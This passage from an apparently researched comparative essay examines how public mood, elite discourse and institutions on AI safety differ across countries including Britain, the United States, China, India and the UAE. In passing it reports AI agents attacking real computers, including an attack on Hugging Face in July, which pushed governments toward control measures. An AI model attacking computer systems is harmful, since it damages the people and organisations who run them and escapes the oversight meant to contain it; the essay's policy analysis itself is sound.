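- **India:** The public became much more nervous in 2025, but the government gave safety less attention at its summit the next year.
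- **China:** The public became more hopeful while official warnings became sharper.
- **Germany:** Optimism rose between 2022 and 2025, and the next year the government decided to create a safety institute.
- **United States:** Concern stayed almost level from 2023 to 2026, while the federal government required safety reports, cancelled the requirement and then asked for voluntary audits.

The American case is the clearest, because national optimism barely changes and so can't by itself explain why policy changed direction twice, first after an election and then after AI agents had attacked real computers. In India and Germany, the government might just be slow to respond to the public, so the pattern there could change in a few years.

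Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret because many things change at once. By the autumn of 2026, models were stronger, some executives wanted a slowdown, and American elections were approaching. It helps to compare how countries responded to the same events. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the Chinese, American and South Korean governments all focused more on control, but none accepted a general slowdown. The dangers seem to have influenced their concerns, while how much they were willing to give up seems to have depended on their position in the AI race.

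### Where the public, elites and institutions part ways

The next table sets the three levels side by side for the countries that earlier sections covered most closely.

| Country | Public mood | Elite discourse | Institutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Worried | Prominent warnings about control | Strong testing, no power to block models |
| United States | Worried | Deeply divided | Weak centre, voluntary promises |
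| France | Fairly worried | Mostly about national industry | Small network, EU law |
| Japan | Lukewarm | Mostly about wider use | Guidance, no frontier duties |
| South Korea | Hopeful | Mostly about catching up | Legal duties, light enforcement |
| China | Very hopeful | Warnings, but no wish to slow down | Voluntary frameworks, strict content rules |
| India | Hopeful, more nervous since 2025 | Development first | Research institute without powers |
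| Singapore | Hopeful | Promotes AI and safety research | Active institute, no general AI law |
| UAE | Apparently hopeful | Strong promotion | Few limits on private companies |

The public, leaders and institutions are most closely aligned in Britain and the UAE. In Britain, both the public and leaders are worried about AI, and there is a serious safety institute, though it doesn't focus on the public's main worries. In the UAE, all three favour adopting AI quickly, though limits on criticism may make them appear to agree more than they do.

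Public and elite attitudes to AI are furthest apart in China and the United States, the two leading AI powers. Chinese scientists and officials warn about dangers that the public rarely raises, while the American government promotes AI even though most Americans don't trust companies to handle it. South Korea's law is stricter than its public mood or its leaders' speeches would suggest.

The hypothesis that optimists dismiss AI safety fits India's summit organisers and the UAE's leaders, who cited AI's benefits as a reason for fewer limits or less talk of safety. It also fits Andreessen and some of Trump's advisers. It fails for Singapore, South Korea and China, where the public is hopeful about AI but there is also research on catastrophic risk, legal duties or official warnings. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment supports only a weaker version, in which optimistic publics give safety less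 weight but don't reject rules.

The common-root hypothesis best fits people who work on AI or study it closely. Yao in China, Yamakawa in Japan, Amodei in the United States and de Zoete in Britain live in countries with very different levels of optimism, but all of them worry because they expect AI to become extremely capable. LeCun and Sacks worry less because they doubt this will happen soon. The hypothesis is a poorer fit for the Beijing students and Gulf rulers who expected great things of AI but showed little fear of it.

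The by-product hypothesis remains the best account of public mood, but the data support some versions of it better than others. Income alone explains little in Pew's 2025 figures. Trust in government is more clearly linked to optimism, but it is uncertain which leads to the other. The effect of state messaging is harder to judge, because it accompanied enthusiasm in China but did not create it in the United States and Japan. People may believe a government's optimism about AI mainly when earlier technologies have improved their lives, as they have in Singapore and China. Pollsters could check this by asking the same people each year about their living standards, trust in government and hopes for AI, and seeing which changes first.
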